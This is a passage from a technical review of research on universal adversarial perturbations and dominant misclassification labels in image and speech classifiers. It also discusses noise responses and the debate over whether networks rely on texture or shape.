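Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, approached the same effect from the other side. Instead of asking for a change of label, they searched for a small pattern δ for which the network's output hardly depends on the photograph:

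f(δ + x) = f(δ) for every photograph x

In practice they maximised the cosine similarity between the two outputs. On VGG19 the resulting pattern sent 92.9 percent of images to "common iguana". (The ICCV paper by Zhang and colleagues tried this objective as well and found it generally inferior to their own, with a fooling rate of 80.2 percent on ResNet152. *Dominant Patterns* gives 94.2 percent for that network, so the ranking of the two objectives probably depends on details of the optimisation.)

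Again the dominant label depended on the images used. For VGG16 it was "sock" with ImageNet photographs, "church" with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and "brain coral" with computer-generated pictures of only four classes. In each case, the network assigned the dominant label to about 85 percent of the images. The label for each setting was stable across repeated runs. For ResNet152 the dominant label was "theater curtain" with both photographic collections, so some networks are less sensitive to the choice of images than others.

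The patterns look like regular textures to people, but VGG16 classified one as a sock and another as a church, each with more than 99 percent confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that visible likeness produces the label, since a repeating texture looks little like a church.

*Dominant Patterns* also reports an experiment that keeps the pattern fixed but changes the labels. Ye and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of VGG19 and trained new final layers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, reaching 87 percent accuracy. When they added the "iguana" pattern they had computed for ImageNet to the new images, the network labelled 99.99 percent of them "frog". The convolutional layers responded to the pattern much as before, and the new final layers mapped that response to one of the CIFAR-10 classes. Frog is arguably the class closest to iguana, which would suggest that the convolutional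 layers had detected something reptile-like, but with a single example it's hard to rule out coincidence.

### Neural collapse

The match between the perturbation's own label and the dominant label, seen in VGG16, also held for all nine networks in *FG-UAP*. Ye and colleagues connect it with neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020.

Late in training, the feature vectors that a network computes for photographs of one class become more and more alike. Write h for the feature vector of one image and μ(c) for the average over class c. The spread within classes is

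Σ(W) = average of (h − μ(c))(h − μ(c))ᵀ

and under neural collapse it shrinks towards zero. A tabby on a sofa and a tabby in a tree are very different arrays of pixels, but near the end of the network they are almost the same vector. A perturbation that pushes one of them into another class is then likely to push the other there too.

If so, an attacker should need very few images of each class. When Ye and colleagues reduced their set from 50 images per class to one, the fooling rate fell by less than a percentage point on each of six convolutional networks.

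They also measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, before and after the attack. The ratio was already small for clean images and became smaller for perturbed ones, which they interpreted as a further collapse towards one new direction in feature space. This result is less striking because they used the network's predicted labels as the classes for perturbed images, and images that the network puts in the same class tend to have similar feature vectors anyway.

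Neural collapse is a good explanation for why one perturbation works on many photographs of the same class. I'm less convinced that it explains why images of different classes are misclassified into the same class. In its ideal form, neural collapse leaves the class averages evenly spaced rather than merging them, so it wouldn't favor any one class. The preference for brain coral must have another cause, most likely how earlier layers respond to patterns within the perturbation's size limit.

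### Dominant labels in speech recognition

These results could still be specific to images. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a small convolutional network that sorts one-word recordings into 12 classes with 85.5 percent accuracy. Ten classes are commands such as "left", "up" and "stop", and the other two are "silence" and "unknown".

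They computed ten universal perturbations with the original algorithm, adapted to sound. The perturbations changed 38 percent of labels on average, and for each one, about 95 percent or more of the changed labels went to two classes. "Left" or "unknown" dominated in nine of the ten runs, and "up" in the other. Recordings that belonged to the dominant class almost always kept their label. This supports the guess that "bird" images withstood the attack on CIFAR-10 because "bird" was the dominant label there.

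The researchers then barred the algorithm from moving towards "left", and "unknown" dominated nine of ten new perturbations. When they barred both classes, "up" dominated seven times, "right" twice and "go" once. The network thus has a ranking of dominant classes, and excluding the top ones lets the next ones dominate.

Like the image networks, the speech network assigned each perturbation to the dominant class with high confidence when the perturbation was the only input. During the first pass of the optimisation, this confidence correlated with the share of recordings assigned to that class, with an average correlation of 0.91 over the ten runs.

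A correlation can't show whether strong class features in the perturbation cause the dominance or are a by-product of it, so Vadillo and colleagues reversed the procedure. Without using any recordings, they searched for small perturbations that the network would, on their own, confidently assign to a chosen class. They made 100 for each of the 12 classes, then added them to recordings. Among the recordings that changed label, between 83 and 96 percent on average went to the chosen class. This is the most direct evidence I know of that class features in a perturbation are enough to determine which class misclassified recordings go to, because the search did not optimize for changing any recording's label.

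Some perturbations were more effective than others. Those for "left" changed 32.6 percent of labels on average and those for "unknown" 30.3 percent, while those for "yes" changed only 16.9 percent. "Left" and "unknown" also dominated when the attack had no target. The researchers propose that the network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than to those of others, and that this sensitivity determines which class dominates.

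### Large regions, shared directions and strong features

If dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed, random changes should often end up there too. To test this in the ICCV paper, Zhang and colleagues added noise strong enough to change 42.7 percent of VGG16's labels. Only 50 of 50,000 images, or 0.1 percent, were classified as brain coral, exactly the share it would get if the images were split evenly among all classes. The dominant label also changes with the class of photographs the attacker trains on. This also counts against the guess, because the regions depend on the network and not on those photographs.

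Vadillo and colleagues sampled a million random inputs from the space of sounds, and the network labelled every one "silence". Judging by this sample, silence has the largest region of any class, yet it was never a dominant class, and the network assigned almost none of the perturbed recordings to it.

I think this rules out the literal form of the hypothesis, but a weaker version could still be true. Random inputs don't resemble photographs or speech, and a class could be rare in the space as a whole yet lie close to most natural images in a few directions. The noise test doesn't rule this out either, because random noise spreads its changes over all directions and moves an input very little in any one of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, to make the guess testable, they had to assume that region size is the only cause and that a label's share is proportional to it.

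The weaker version is close to the other geometric explanation, which is that the perturbations for different images share directions. The smallest perturbation that changes a photograph's label can be pictured as an arrow. If the arrows for different photographs pointed in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could change the labels of many images. Vadillo and colleagues describe how the discoverers of universal perturbations collected such arrows and used singular value decomposition, a method that finds the few directions accounting for most of a set of vectors. Random combinations of these leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of new images, compared with about 10 percent for random perturbations of the same size.

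The speech network gave a similar result once the researchers represented the sounds by their frequencies instead of raw waveforms. Random combinations of up to 100 leading directions changed about 48 percent of labels, compared with 17 percent for directions derived from random noise.

Shared directions explain why universal perturbations exist, but not why the errors fall into the same few classes. Two photographs pushed in the same direction could still cross into different classes. Work by Jetley, Lord and Torr in 2018, as summarised by Vadillo and colleagues, found that the directions along which a network's boundaries curve most strongly are tied to particular classes. Moving further along one of these directions steadily raises or lowers the network's confidence in one class. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), networks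 also use these directions to reach high accuracy. On this view, better engineering could not remove the weakness without reducing accuracy.

This brings the geometric account very close to the feature account. A direction in image space is a pattern of pixel changes, and a direction that raises confidence in brain coral contains what the network treats as features of brain coral. Zhang and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that their finding agrees with Jetley's on this point, but the two groups differ over whether curvature is needed. Jetley and colleagues argue that universal perturbations behave like features by exploiting highly curved directions, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the perturbations contain features independently of any image, and their explanation does not use the shape of the boundaries.

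The network's response to the perturbation alone favours the feature account. The label for that input matches the dominant label on network after network, whereas a theory about boundaries near natural photographs makes no obvious prediction for an input with no photograph in it. The reversed experiment with speech also supports the feature account. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a feature is dominant is that its label dominates. Avoiding this requires measuring sensitivity independently of the attack. The fooling rates for "left" and "yes" come close to such a measure, though they too come from adding perturbations to recordings.

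Neither account makes a dominant label inevitable. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye and colleagues compare several universal attacks on VGG19. With the original algorithm, the most frequent label received only 15.7 percent of images. With NAG, which trains a second network to generate many different perturbations, the most frequent label received 1.6 percent, although NAG fools VGG19 on 83.8 percent of images. If that 1.6 percent pools many perturbations, each might still have had its own dominant label. How strongly the labels concentrate therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

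The features are also specific to a particular network. Zhang and colleagues remark that patterns like sea lions are visible in their "sea lion" perturbations on close inspection. One perturbation, computed on ResNet152, made that network classify 70 percent of images as sea lions. On VGG16, the same perturbation changed 55 percent of the labels, but only 1.6 percent of images were classified as sea lions. A perturbation computed on VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, raised that share to 44.5 percent. If visible likeness were what mattered, both perturbations should have produced the sea lion label on VGG16 about equally often.

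## What classifiers answer when shown only noise or a repeating pattern

### Where the brain coral claim comes from

Zhao and colleagues remark in one sentence that the labels Google Cloud Vision gave their adversarial images fit recent findings. In those findings, adversarial images tend to fall into dominant classes "visually similar to random perturbation patterns", such as brain coral. Zhao and colleagues cite the ICCV paper by Zhang and colleagues on universal perturbations made without training data.

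That paper reports the brain coral result but makes no such comparison. The main text mentions the class only where Zhang and colleagues compare VGG16's labels under a universal perturbation with its labels under random noise, as evidence against the large-region hypothesis. The supplement mentions it once more, as the dominant label for a perturbation computed only from photographs of carbonara, apparently also for VGG16. Neither passage describes what the coral or the perturbation looks like.

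The citation supports brain coral as the dominant label for universal perturbations, apparently on a single network. The word "random" is the most misleading part of the sentence, because Zhang and colleagues optimised the perturbation, and their actual random noise gave brain coral no more than an equal share. The sentence also covers adversarial images in general. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for every image, which is a different kind of attack from the one they cite.

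The supplement remarks on a likeness between a pattern and its predicted class only once, for "window screen". Most networks gave that label to a plain checkerboard shown without a photograph, and Zhang and colleagues noticed a checkerboard pattern in ImageNet's pictures of window screens.

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Co, de Maupeou and colleagues tested computer-generated textures and found that one kind often led classifiers to answer "brain coral". They also tested whether perturbed images are assigned to classes whose texture resembles the pattern, and concluded that this held for only a few of their patterns.

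### White noise has no ridges

As patterns, white noise and brain coral are close to opposites. In white noise each pixel value is independent of the others, so knowing one tells nothing about its neighbour. On a brain coral, whose ridges keep a nearly even width, a point on a ridge has mostly ridge right next to it, a valley about one ridge-width away, and another ridge beyond that. If v(p) is the brightness at point p, measured from the average, then white noise satisfies

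average of v(p) · v(q) = 0 for any two different points p and q

For a ridged pattern, the same average is positive at very short distances, negative at about one ridge-width, and positive again at about two.

The filters in a convolutional network add up weighted pixel values over small neighbourhoods, so they respond more strongly to a pattern that matches their weights than to random noise. Suppose a filter has 27 weights (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), each +1 or −1, and a perturbation moves every pixel value up or down by ε. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the filter's output typically changes by about √27 · ε, or 5.2ε. If they match the signs of the weights, the output changes by 27ε, about five times as much. For a filter of 11 by 11 pixels, which has 363 weights, the matching pattern has about nineteen times the effect of a random one. An attacker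 who follows the gradient looks for roughly this kind of match across all the layers at once.

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, isolated the effect of how pixel changes are arranged. They randomly moved every pixel value in 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes up or down by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 steps out of 255). The average accuracy of four networks was 81.8 percent both before and after the change.

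They then made adversarial perturbations of the same size. For each photograph they ran I-FGSM, which they call BIM, on 270 other networks, averaged the results, and kept only the signs, so that every pixel value again moved by 0.02. Accuracy fell to 13.2 percent. The two perturbations differed only in which pixel values went up and which went down.

Menn and colleagues didn't report which wrong labels the photographs received, so this comparison shows the strength of structured perturbations but not which labels they produce. It also shows that an adversarial perturbation is a poor example of "random" change, even if it looks like static at first glance when magnified.

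### Networks shown nothing but noise

To find out which labels noise alone receives, Menn and colleagues generated 1,000 images of Gaussian white noise, matching the mean and variance of ImageNet's photographs, and gave them to the same four networks.

| Network | Most frequent label | Share (%) | Second label | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | chain mail | 99.3 | prayer rug | 0.3 |
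| DenseNet121 | prayer rug | 93.6 | chain mail | 6.0 |
| VGG16 | doormat | 98.9 | sandbar | 1.0 |
| ResNet50 | window screen | 78.8 | jean | 13.7 |

The predictions are as concentrated in a few labels as under the best universal attacks, and nearly all of these labels are for surfaces of some kind. ResNet50 used the most labels, six, and its rarer ones included "tennis ball" and "armadillo". The full lists cover all the noise images, and none of the four networks labeled any of them "brain coral".

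VGG16 is the most useful network to compare, because brain coral is its dominant label in two separate studies of universal perturbations. It labelled white noise "doormat" instead. ResNet50 labelled most of the noise "window screen", but it labelled half of the images "bubble" when the universal perturbation by Ye and colleagues was added. For both networks, the dominant label under universal perturbations differs from the label for noise, which suggests that dominant labels aren't simply the labels of noise. The research groups may have used differently trained copies of these networks, which weakens the comparison a little.

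Menn and colleagues explain their result with what they call a complementary class. Chain mail, prayer rugs, doormats and window screens all contain basic shapes such as grids and squares. The network might default to such classes unless the image contains evidence for something more specific. Noise contains no such evidence, so it would get one of these default labels.

The idea came from their work on CIFAR-10. The averaged perturbations for cat pictures showed hardly any outline of a cat, yet networks labelled the perturbations "cat". So the researchers gave 100 noise images to four networks trained on CIFAR-10. DenseNet40 labelled all of them "cat" and ResNet56 labelled all of them "bird". PyramidNet110 labelled 95 "cat" and 5 "bird", and DiaResNet164 labelled 77 "cat" and 23 "bird".

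Cats and birds are not texture-like classes, so a classifier can strongly prefer one label under noise even when that class doesn't look like noise. Menn and colleagues suggest that because cats and birds appear in so many shapes and poses, a network learns few fixed features for them and comes to assign those labels to images it can't otherwise classify. They didn't test this explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with their account of ImageNet, where the supposed complementary classes are visually simple and uniform.

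### Why noise might have a favourite class

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, tested one mechanism for such a default. Dai had trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that it labelled nearly all random noise "bird". The last layer of such a network computes the logits as

y = wᵀx + b

where x is the feature vector, w holds the weights and b is a fixed number for each class, called the bias. If noise triggered none of the network's feature detectors, x would be close to zero, the logits would be close to b, and the class with the largest bias would win. Dai checked the numbers and found that "bird" didn't have the largest bias, and that the term wᵀx was far from small. Noise is therefore not a blank input as far as the network is concerned. It produces a substantial feature vector, which happens to point towards "bird".

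Dai then retrained the network from different random starting weights and also trained a VGG-16, and both again labelled the noise "bird". That suggested a cause in the training photographs, but when Dai grouped the original images into clusters, the bird pictures didn't stand out. Dai suggests that many birds may appear against grainy backgrounds, but hasn't tested this. The three networks that tended to label noise "cat" in the study by Menn and colleagues show that the dataset alone doesn't determine which class is chosen.

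Dai's two-class networks show more clearly what a fallback might be. One, trained only on cats and dogs, labelled all the noise "cat", along with 93.1 percent of ships and 91.9 percent of planes, but it labelled 72.5 percent of horses "dog". Such a network could reach good accuracy by detecting only dog features and labelling everything else "cat". Horses have some of those features, which ships and noise lack. A second network, trained on planes and dogs, labelled 99.7 percent of the noise "plane".

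The fallback class also depends on which labels are available. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, added white noise to photographs and sorted the networks' responses into 16 everyday categories. They measured the spread of the responses by their entropy:

H = −[p(1) · log₂ p(1) + … + p(16) · log₂ p(16)]

where p(i) is the share of responses in category i. An even spread gives 4 bits, and a single category for everything gives 0. Under heavy noise, the entropy for AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell almost to 0, because both networks put practically every image in the category "bottle". Of the 16 categories, "keyboard" has the most obvious repeating pattern, and it didn't win.

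Geirhos and colleagues found that networks shown degraded photographs did not choose categories in proportion to how often those categories occurred in training, as a sensible guesser with no information would. The preferred categories usually differed between networks and between types of degradation, such as adding noise or lowering contrast. The differences between types of degradation are a serious problem for a simple version of the fallback hypothesis, in which each network has one class that it chooses whenever evidence is missing.

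ImageNet classifiers don't always label noise as a texture either. According to *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), Inception-v4's top predictions for 100 images of random noise were "kite" (in ImageNet, a bird of prey) and "envelope", with average probabilities of only 8.4 and 3.1 percent. The paper's own classifier can decline to choose a label, and it declined for all 100 images. Inception-v4 was more confident about paintings, which were also unfamiliar but had structure. It assigned 7 of 11 paintings, with a probability above 50 percent, to classes such as "coil", "poncho", "spider web" and "rapeseed".

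The type of noise may also make a large difference. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) tested ResNet152 on a million noise images built from small wave-like patches. Just over half of ImageNet's classes received at least one image, whereas Menn and colleagues saw at most six classes per network. The comparison is rough, because the wave-based images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the network had learned from images of 224 by 224, but a little structure in the noise seems to spread the labels over many more classes.

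### Stripes and checkerboards

Unoptimised patterns such as checkerboards are a better test than adversarial perturbations of whether a classifier chooses a class because the image resembles it. A checkerboard's appearance doesn't depend on the network, whereas an optimised perturbation may look like the winning class as a by-product of the attack's search.

Zhang and colleagues tried three such patterns with a larger budget of 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. Two were striped, with lines two pixels wide, and the third was a checkerboard of two-by-two-pixel squares.

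| Pattern added to the photographs | Average accuracy of eight networks (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 67.3 |
| Horizontal lines | 35.9 |
| Vertical lines | 32.3 |
| Checkerboard | 25.3 |

Individual networks varied widely around the average. With the checkerboard, accuracy fell to 3.1 percent for VGG-19 and 2.3 percent for MobileNet v2, but only to 50.5 percent for SENet. The researchers also compared VGG16's responses layer by layer. Noise mainly affected the first few layers, while the checkerboard most affected the middle ones. This is consistent with early filters canceling out most of the noise but passing on a regular pattern.

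The evidence on labels is weaker. Most networks labelled the checkerboard "window screen" when it was the only input, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many photographs received that label after they added the pattern. A checkerboard resembles a window screen, which is a fine square mesh. But in the test by Menn and colleagues, ResNet50 also labelled most of its white noise "window screen", so we can't conclude from the label alone that a network has recognised a mesh.

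### Procedural noise

Procedural noise produces a larger range of patterns. Film and game studios use it to generate surfaces such as marble or clouds from a short formula. Co and colleagues tested two kinds of procedural noise in their 2018 paper.

For Perlin noise, the program places random slopes at the points of a grid and blends them into a smooth landscape of hills and hollows, S(x, y). Co and colleagues then passed the height through a sine function:

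G(x, y) = sin(2π · φ · S(x, y))

The sine turns the landscape into alternating light and dark bands that follow its contour lines. A larger φ gives more, thinner bands. The bands wind without a fixed direction and look fairly similar to the ridges of a brain coral.

Gabor noise consists of many copies of one small wave, scattered at random and added together. Each copy is a cosine wave that fades out from its centre:

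g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

Here λ sets the width of the stripes, ω sets their direction, and σ sets how quickly the wave fades. The pattern looks like brushed stripes with a single direction and more like a weave with several. Many first-layer filters in image networks have a similar shape, so Co and colleagues expected the networks to be sensitive to this pattern.

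They generated 1,000 patterns of each kind with random settings, scaled them to change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they used 10,000 random noise patterns that changed every pixel value by the full 16. The table gives the share of photographs that Inception v3 misclassified.

| Pattern | Least effective (%) | Median (%) | Most effective (%) |
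|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Gabor noise | 24.7 | 49.1 | 61.8 |
| Perlin noise | 26.4 | 57.7 | 73.2 |

These are error rates, not fooling rates, and Inception v3 already mislabelled 22.3 percent of the clean photographs. Random noise therefore added less than 5 percentage points to the typical error rate, while a typical Perlin pattern added 35. An attacker needs no access to the network to use these patterns, but does need some luck in choosing the settings. The most effective patterns also worked well across networks. One Perlin pattern produced an error rate of 86.7 percent on VGG-19, 77.4 percent on ResNet-50 and 73.2 percent on Inception v3.

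Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) measured fooling rates directly in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, using a smaller perturbation limit of 12. The median Gabor pattern changed 55.5 percent of VGG-19's labels, compared with 21.0 percent for random noise. The figures were 46.8 and 25.8 percent on ResNet-50, and 34.9 and 13.2 percent on Inception v3. ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor patterns, so a single general weakness can't explain both effects.

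In the 2018 paper, a relatively large number of the images mislabelled under Perlin noise were classified as "brain coral", and "maze" and "shower curtain" were often among each network's five most frequent wrong labels. Under Gabor noise, no wrong label was consistently the most common across the networks. With the Gabor pattern that worked best on Inception v3, 37.8 percent of the mislabelled images, or about 23 percent of all images, were classified as "window screen". Another pattern had nearly as high an error rate, 58.9 percent, but its most frequent label, "quilt", accounted for only 6 percent of the mislabelled images.

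Most patterns behaved more like the quilt example. For about 80 percent of the Perlin patterns, the most frequent wrong label covered at most 10 percent of the images, and for about 90 percent of the Gabor patterns it covered at most 9 percent. Co and colleagues conclude that procedural noise mostly exploits low-level features that don't belong to any particular class. That seems to explain why the patterns fool networks. But 10 percent is still 100 times the 0.1 percent each label would get if all were equally common, so a pattern near that limit clearly shifts images towards one label, though far less than an optimised perturbation, which can reach 93 percent on VGG16.

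Among the results with unoptimised patterns, the frequent "brain coral" labels under Perlin noise fit the resemblance claim best. The noise has winding bands that look like the ridges of brain coral and also like mazes, another label the classifiers gave. However, Co and colleagues don't report what share of the labels were brain coral or sort the patterns by how coral-like they look. If classifiers gave that label equally often for thin-banded and broad-banded patterns, the resemblance would matter much less.

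### Resemblance or fallback

Two explanations remain for a label like "brain coral". The resemblance explanation is that the network chooses the class because the class's training photographs share features with the pattern. The fallback explanation is that the perturbation hides the evidence for the correct class, and the network defaults to a particular class when evidence is missing. Zhao and colleagues propose a version of the fallback explanation for Google Cloud Vision, conjecturing that the service might return certain labels when its certainty is low.

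Some of the evidence suggests that classifiers have a fallback class. CIFAR-10 networks classify noise as "cat" or "bird", though it looks like neither. "Bird" was also the only CIFAR-10 class that kept its accuracy under the universal perturbation by Benz and colleagues, probably because it was the dominant label for perturbed images. Benz and colleagues used a ResNet-18, as Dai did, so noise and perturbed photographs may go to the same class on CIFAR-10. Vadillo and colleagues found the opposite with speech, where random inputs were all classified as "silence" but perturbed recordings almost never were.

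An object detector, unlike a classifier, doesn't have to return a label. Co and colleagues added their procedural noise to photographs and tested YOLO v3, a network that draws boxes around the objects it finds. With the noise, it missed many more people, but the boxes it did draw around people were slightly more often correct, so the noise mostly hid people and seldom caused false detections of them. For zebras, both misses and false detections increased. The zebras' stripes may explain the false detections, though Co and colleagues don't make that connection.

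Brain coral doesn't seem to be VGG16's fallback when it lacks evidence for any class. When random noise was added to photographs, the network chose brain coral only as often as an even split among classes would produce, and it classified noise alone as "doormat". Under the fallback explanation, the default class should also win narrowly, as "kite" did on Inception-v4, but networks assign universal perturbations to their dominant labels with high confidence.

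Resemblance in the network's features therefore better explains the brain coral labels on VGG16. People may not notice this resemblance, and experiments with human judges would be needed to test whether they do. The perturbation could also suppress a cat's features and supply a coral's in the same attack.

A cleaner test would use one network and remove evidence from its images in several ways, such as blur, low contrast, white noise and a ridged pattern, each adjusted until it changes the same share of labels. If all of them led to the same class, that class would be a fallback for when evidence is missing. If only the ridged pattern led to brain coral, and the effect faded as the ridges became wider or straighter, that would support the explanation that the pattern resembles brain coral. Shuffling the pixels of the ridged pattern would be a useful control because it destroys the ridges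 but keeps every pixel value.

The test also needs a measure of likeness that doesn't depend on the attack. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024) describes one. The researchers showed a network images of 47 kinds of texture and recorded the share of each texture's images that it assigned to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found both expected and unexpected pairings of texture and class. Such a table, made in advance, could be used to predict which class the network should favour for a given pattern.

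Retraining could settle the matter more directly. *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018) added a class of random noise to the training data and found that this marginally improved classification of ordinary photographs. The same could be done with a broader class of meaningless images, including blurs, flat colours and several kinds of noise but no ridges. If the retrained network put photographs with added Perlin noise in the new class, the old network had probably been choosing brain coral because no other class fit better. If the retrained network still classified them as brain coral, it must be detecting something in the pattern that it also detects in the coral.

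## Why fine texture counts as evidence for a class

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a pattern that fills the frame activates them in more places than a compact object does. A faint texture can therefore influence the predicted class more than a clearly visible object does.

### Adding up patches

In ResNet-50, the layers gradually reduce a 224 by 224 image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own list of numbers. Pooling, the step that merges neighbouring values into one, then averages the 49 lists into a single feature vector. Each logit is a weighted sum of that vector, so it is also an average over the cells:

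z(c) = b(c) + [e(c, 1) + … + e(c, 49)] / 49

Here e(c, p) is the evidence for class c in cell p, and b(c) is the bias of that class.

In an invented example, a cat covers 12 of the 49 cells, and each of those cells contributes 20 to "tabby", so their total of 240 adds 4.9 to the tabby logit. A faint ridged perturbation contributes only 6 per cell to "brain coral", but it covers all 49 cells, so its total of 294 adds 6.0 to the coral logit. If the biases are equal, the coral logit is higher, even though tabby gets 20 to coral's 6 in every cell that shows the cat. The two classes would tie if the pattern covered only 40 cells, and a single cell of it would add just 0.12 to the coral logit.

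If each cell instead added or subtracted 6 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, as happens within a single filter, and the average would typically be only about 0.9 above or below zero.

Real cells are less independent than this, because each one depends on much more than a 49th of the image. VGG16, the network best known for the brain coral label, feeds its final grid into a layer with separate weights for every position instead of averaging it, so the formula describes VGG16 only loosely.

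### Classifiers limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge built networks for which the sum over patches is a much more accurate description. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each cell depends on a region at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, so they can't detect whether a head is attached to a body.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a version in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture gave no clue to the class. The researchers tested each network on the version they had trained it on. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class has one of the five highest logits.

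| Network | Largest region (pixels) | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no added limit | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Evidence from 9 by 9 pixel squares, each covering 81 of the image's 50,176 pixels, is enough to put the right class in the top five for 70 percent of photographs. Replacing the photographs' original textures with those of paintings removes most of this accuracy.

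Geirhos and colleagues also cite a 2015 finding by Gatys and colleagues that a simple classifier given only a network's texture statistics was almost as accurate as the full network. These statistics record which features occur together but not where. Local detail is therefore enough for most ImageNet labels, though an ordinary ResNet-50 could still rely on something else, since it receives the whole image.

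### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks follow shape or texture by making pictures in which the two point to different classes. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, such as close-ups of animal skin or rows of bottles, from the same 16 everyday categories. A style-transfer program redrew the objects with the textures to produce 1,280 test images. In one example, a cat has elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

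All four networks in the test had classified every source picture correctly. Human participants saw each test image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture. The last two columns of the table repeat the results for universal perturbations from *FG-UAP*.

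| Network | Texture choices (%) | Most frequent label under attack | Share of images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.8 | brain coral | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9 | bubble | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 68.8 | brain coral | 82.2 |
| AlexNet | 57.1 | pillow | 35.2 |

VGG-16 ranks first on both measures and AlexNet last, as one would expect if reliance on texture concentrated the wrong labels in a few classes. But ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet rank in opposite orders on the two measures, and four networks are too few to establish a trend.

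The preference for texture depends on the training data. After Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its share of shape choices rose from 22 to 81 percent. The retrained network could be used to test whether reliance on texture produces texture-like dominant labels such as "brain coral". If it does, universal perturbations computed for this network should lead to such labels less often.

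### Removing texture instead

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the cue-conflict test biased its results. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. The style-transfer program applied the texture to both the background and the object, so the whole image contained evidence for the texture class, but only part of it contained evidence for the shape class.

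The last objection repeats the point about summing over patches. A network with no particular bias toward texture would still classify a picture by its texture if texture covered more of it. The test is therefore a poor measure of bias, but this effect of area supports the explanation for universal perturbations, which can also cover the whole frame.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose tiles were about 37 pixels wide. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

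| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle (%) | 6 × 6 shuffle (%) | Smoothed (%) | Greyscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The fine shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended much more on texture, so the reliance on shape or texture varies with the subject matter. The researchers acknowledge that the smoothing filter leaves some texture and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles.

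Their comparison assumes that shuffling and smoothing do similar amounts of damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute this. A large drop in accuracy could mean that the network relied on the missing cue, or just that the change destroyed more of what distinguishes one category from another. They estimate the destruction with a separate set of hand-designed image features:

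SDI = 1 − J(changed) / J(clean)

J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. The researchers blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, then compared results at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

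This reply doesn't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled tiles with smooth warping. At one representative setting of each operation, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, so the switch to warping may account for much of the reversal. Blur also weakens edges, so part of its effect could come from lost shape. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks and images they tested.

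A third group rebuilt the test images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the original score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. They also object to restricting the answers to a few categories. Their own test presents shape and texture in separate images and uses the rank r of the correct class among all the network's labels:

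texture sensitivity = average of 1/r

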